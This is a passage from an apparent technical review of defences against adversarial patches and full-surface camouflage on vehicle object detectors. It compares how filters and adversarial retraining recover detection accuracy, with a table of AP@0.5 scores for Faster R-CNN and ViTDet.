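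The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports how much each defence lowered the detectors' average AP on ordinary pictures, which was 92.7% without a defence. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard lowered it by at most 0.02 points, PAD by 1.3, NutNet by 3.3 and LGS by 6.1. These figures appear to be for the defences before retraining, so they don't show whether the extra training caused more false alarms.

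They also come from photographs of pedestrians. Many vehicles on the street carry advertisements, murals or anime artwork, and a check that treats unusual decoration as an attack could flag many of them. It could raise far more false alarms for vehicles than for pedestrians in ordinary clothes.

### Defences against full-surface camouflage

Blacking out a patch makes sense when the patch hides only part of a person. If the pattern covers a whole car, blacking it out also removes most of the evidence that a car is there. Zheng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with patches. Defences located larger patches more accurately, but the detector was then worse at finding the person. A system could instead raise an alarm about the odd-looking area, which might be enough for a guard.

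Fang and colleagues are among the few to have tested any defence against full-surface camouflage. They applied two standard filters to their edited everyday photographs before running the detector. These are the AP@0.5 scores as percentages:

| Detector | Style copied from | Unedited | Camouflaged | After denoising | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | surroundings | 85.6 | 15.0 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
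| Faster R-CNN | typical element | 85.6 | 16.6 | 28.2 | 25.4 |
| ViTDet | surroundings | 91.4 | 19.2 | 36.4 | 25.5 |
| ViTDet | typical element | 91.4 | 12.5 | 27.4 | 23.0 |

Denoising recovered only about a fifth of the lost AP, and smoothing recovered less. Fang and colleagues argue that their method changes the vehicle's whole appearance instead of adding pixel noise, which such filters can remove. They don't report how much the filters weaken detection of unedited vehicles, so the filters' overall benefit is unclear.

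Adversarial training looks more promising. Developers add camouflaged cars, labelled "car", to the detector's training pictures, so that it learns to recognise them without a separate step to find or cover the pattern. *RAUCA* (2024), which introduced a strong full-surface camouflage, recommends this, as do Xie and colleagues. Neither gives figures for how many camouflaged cars a retrained detector would find or how many ordinary cars it would start to miss.

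The patch results suggest retraining would work well against patterns developers had already collected. Ordinary-looking graffiti might stay out of the training set for longer than Russia's stripes. But if the attacker publishes the method, as most of these researchers have, developers can generate thousands of examples without seeing the car.
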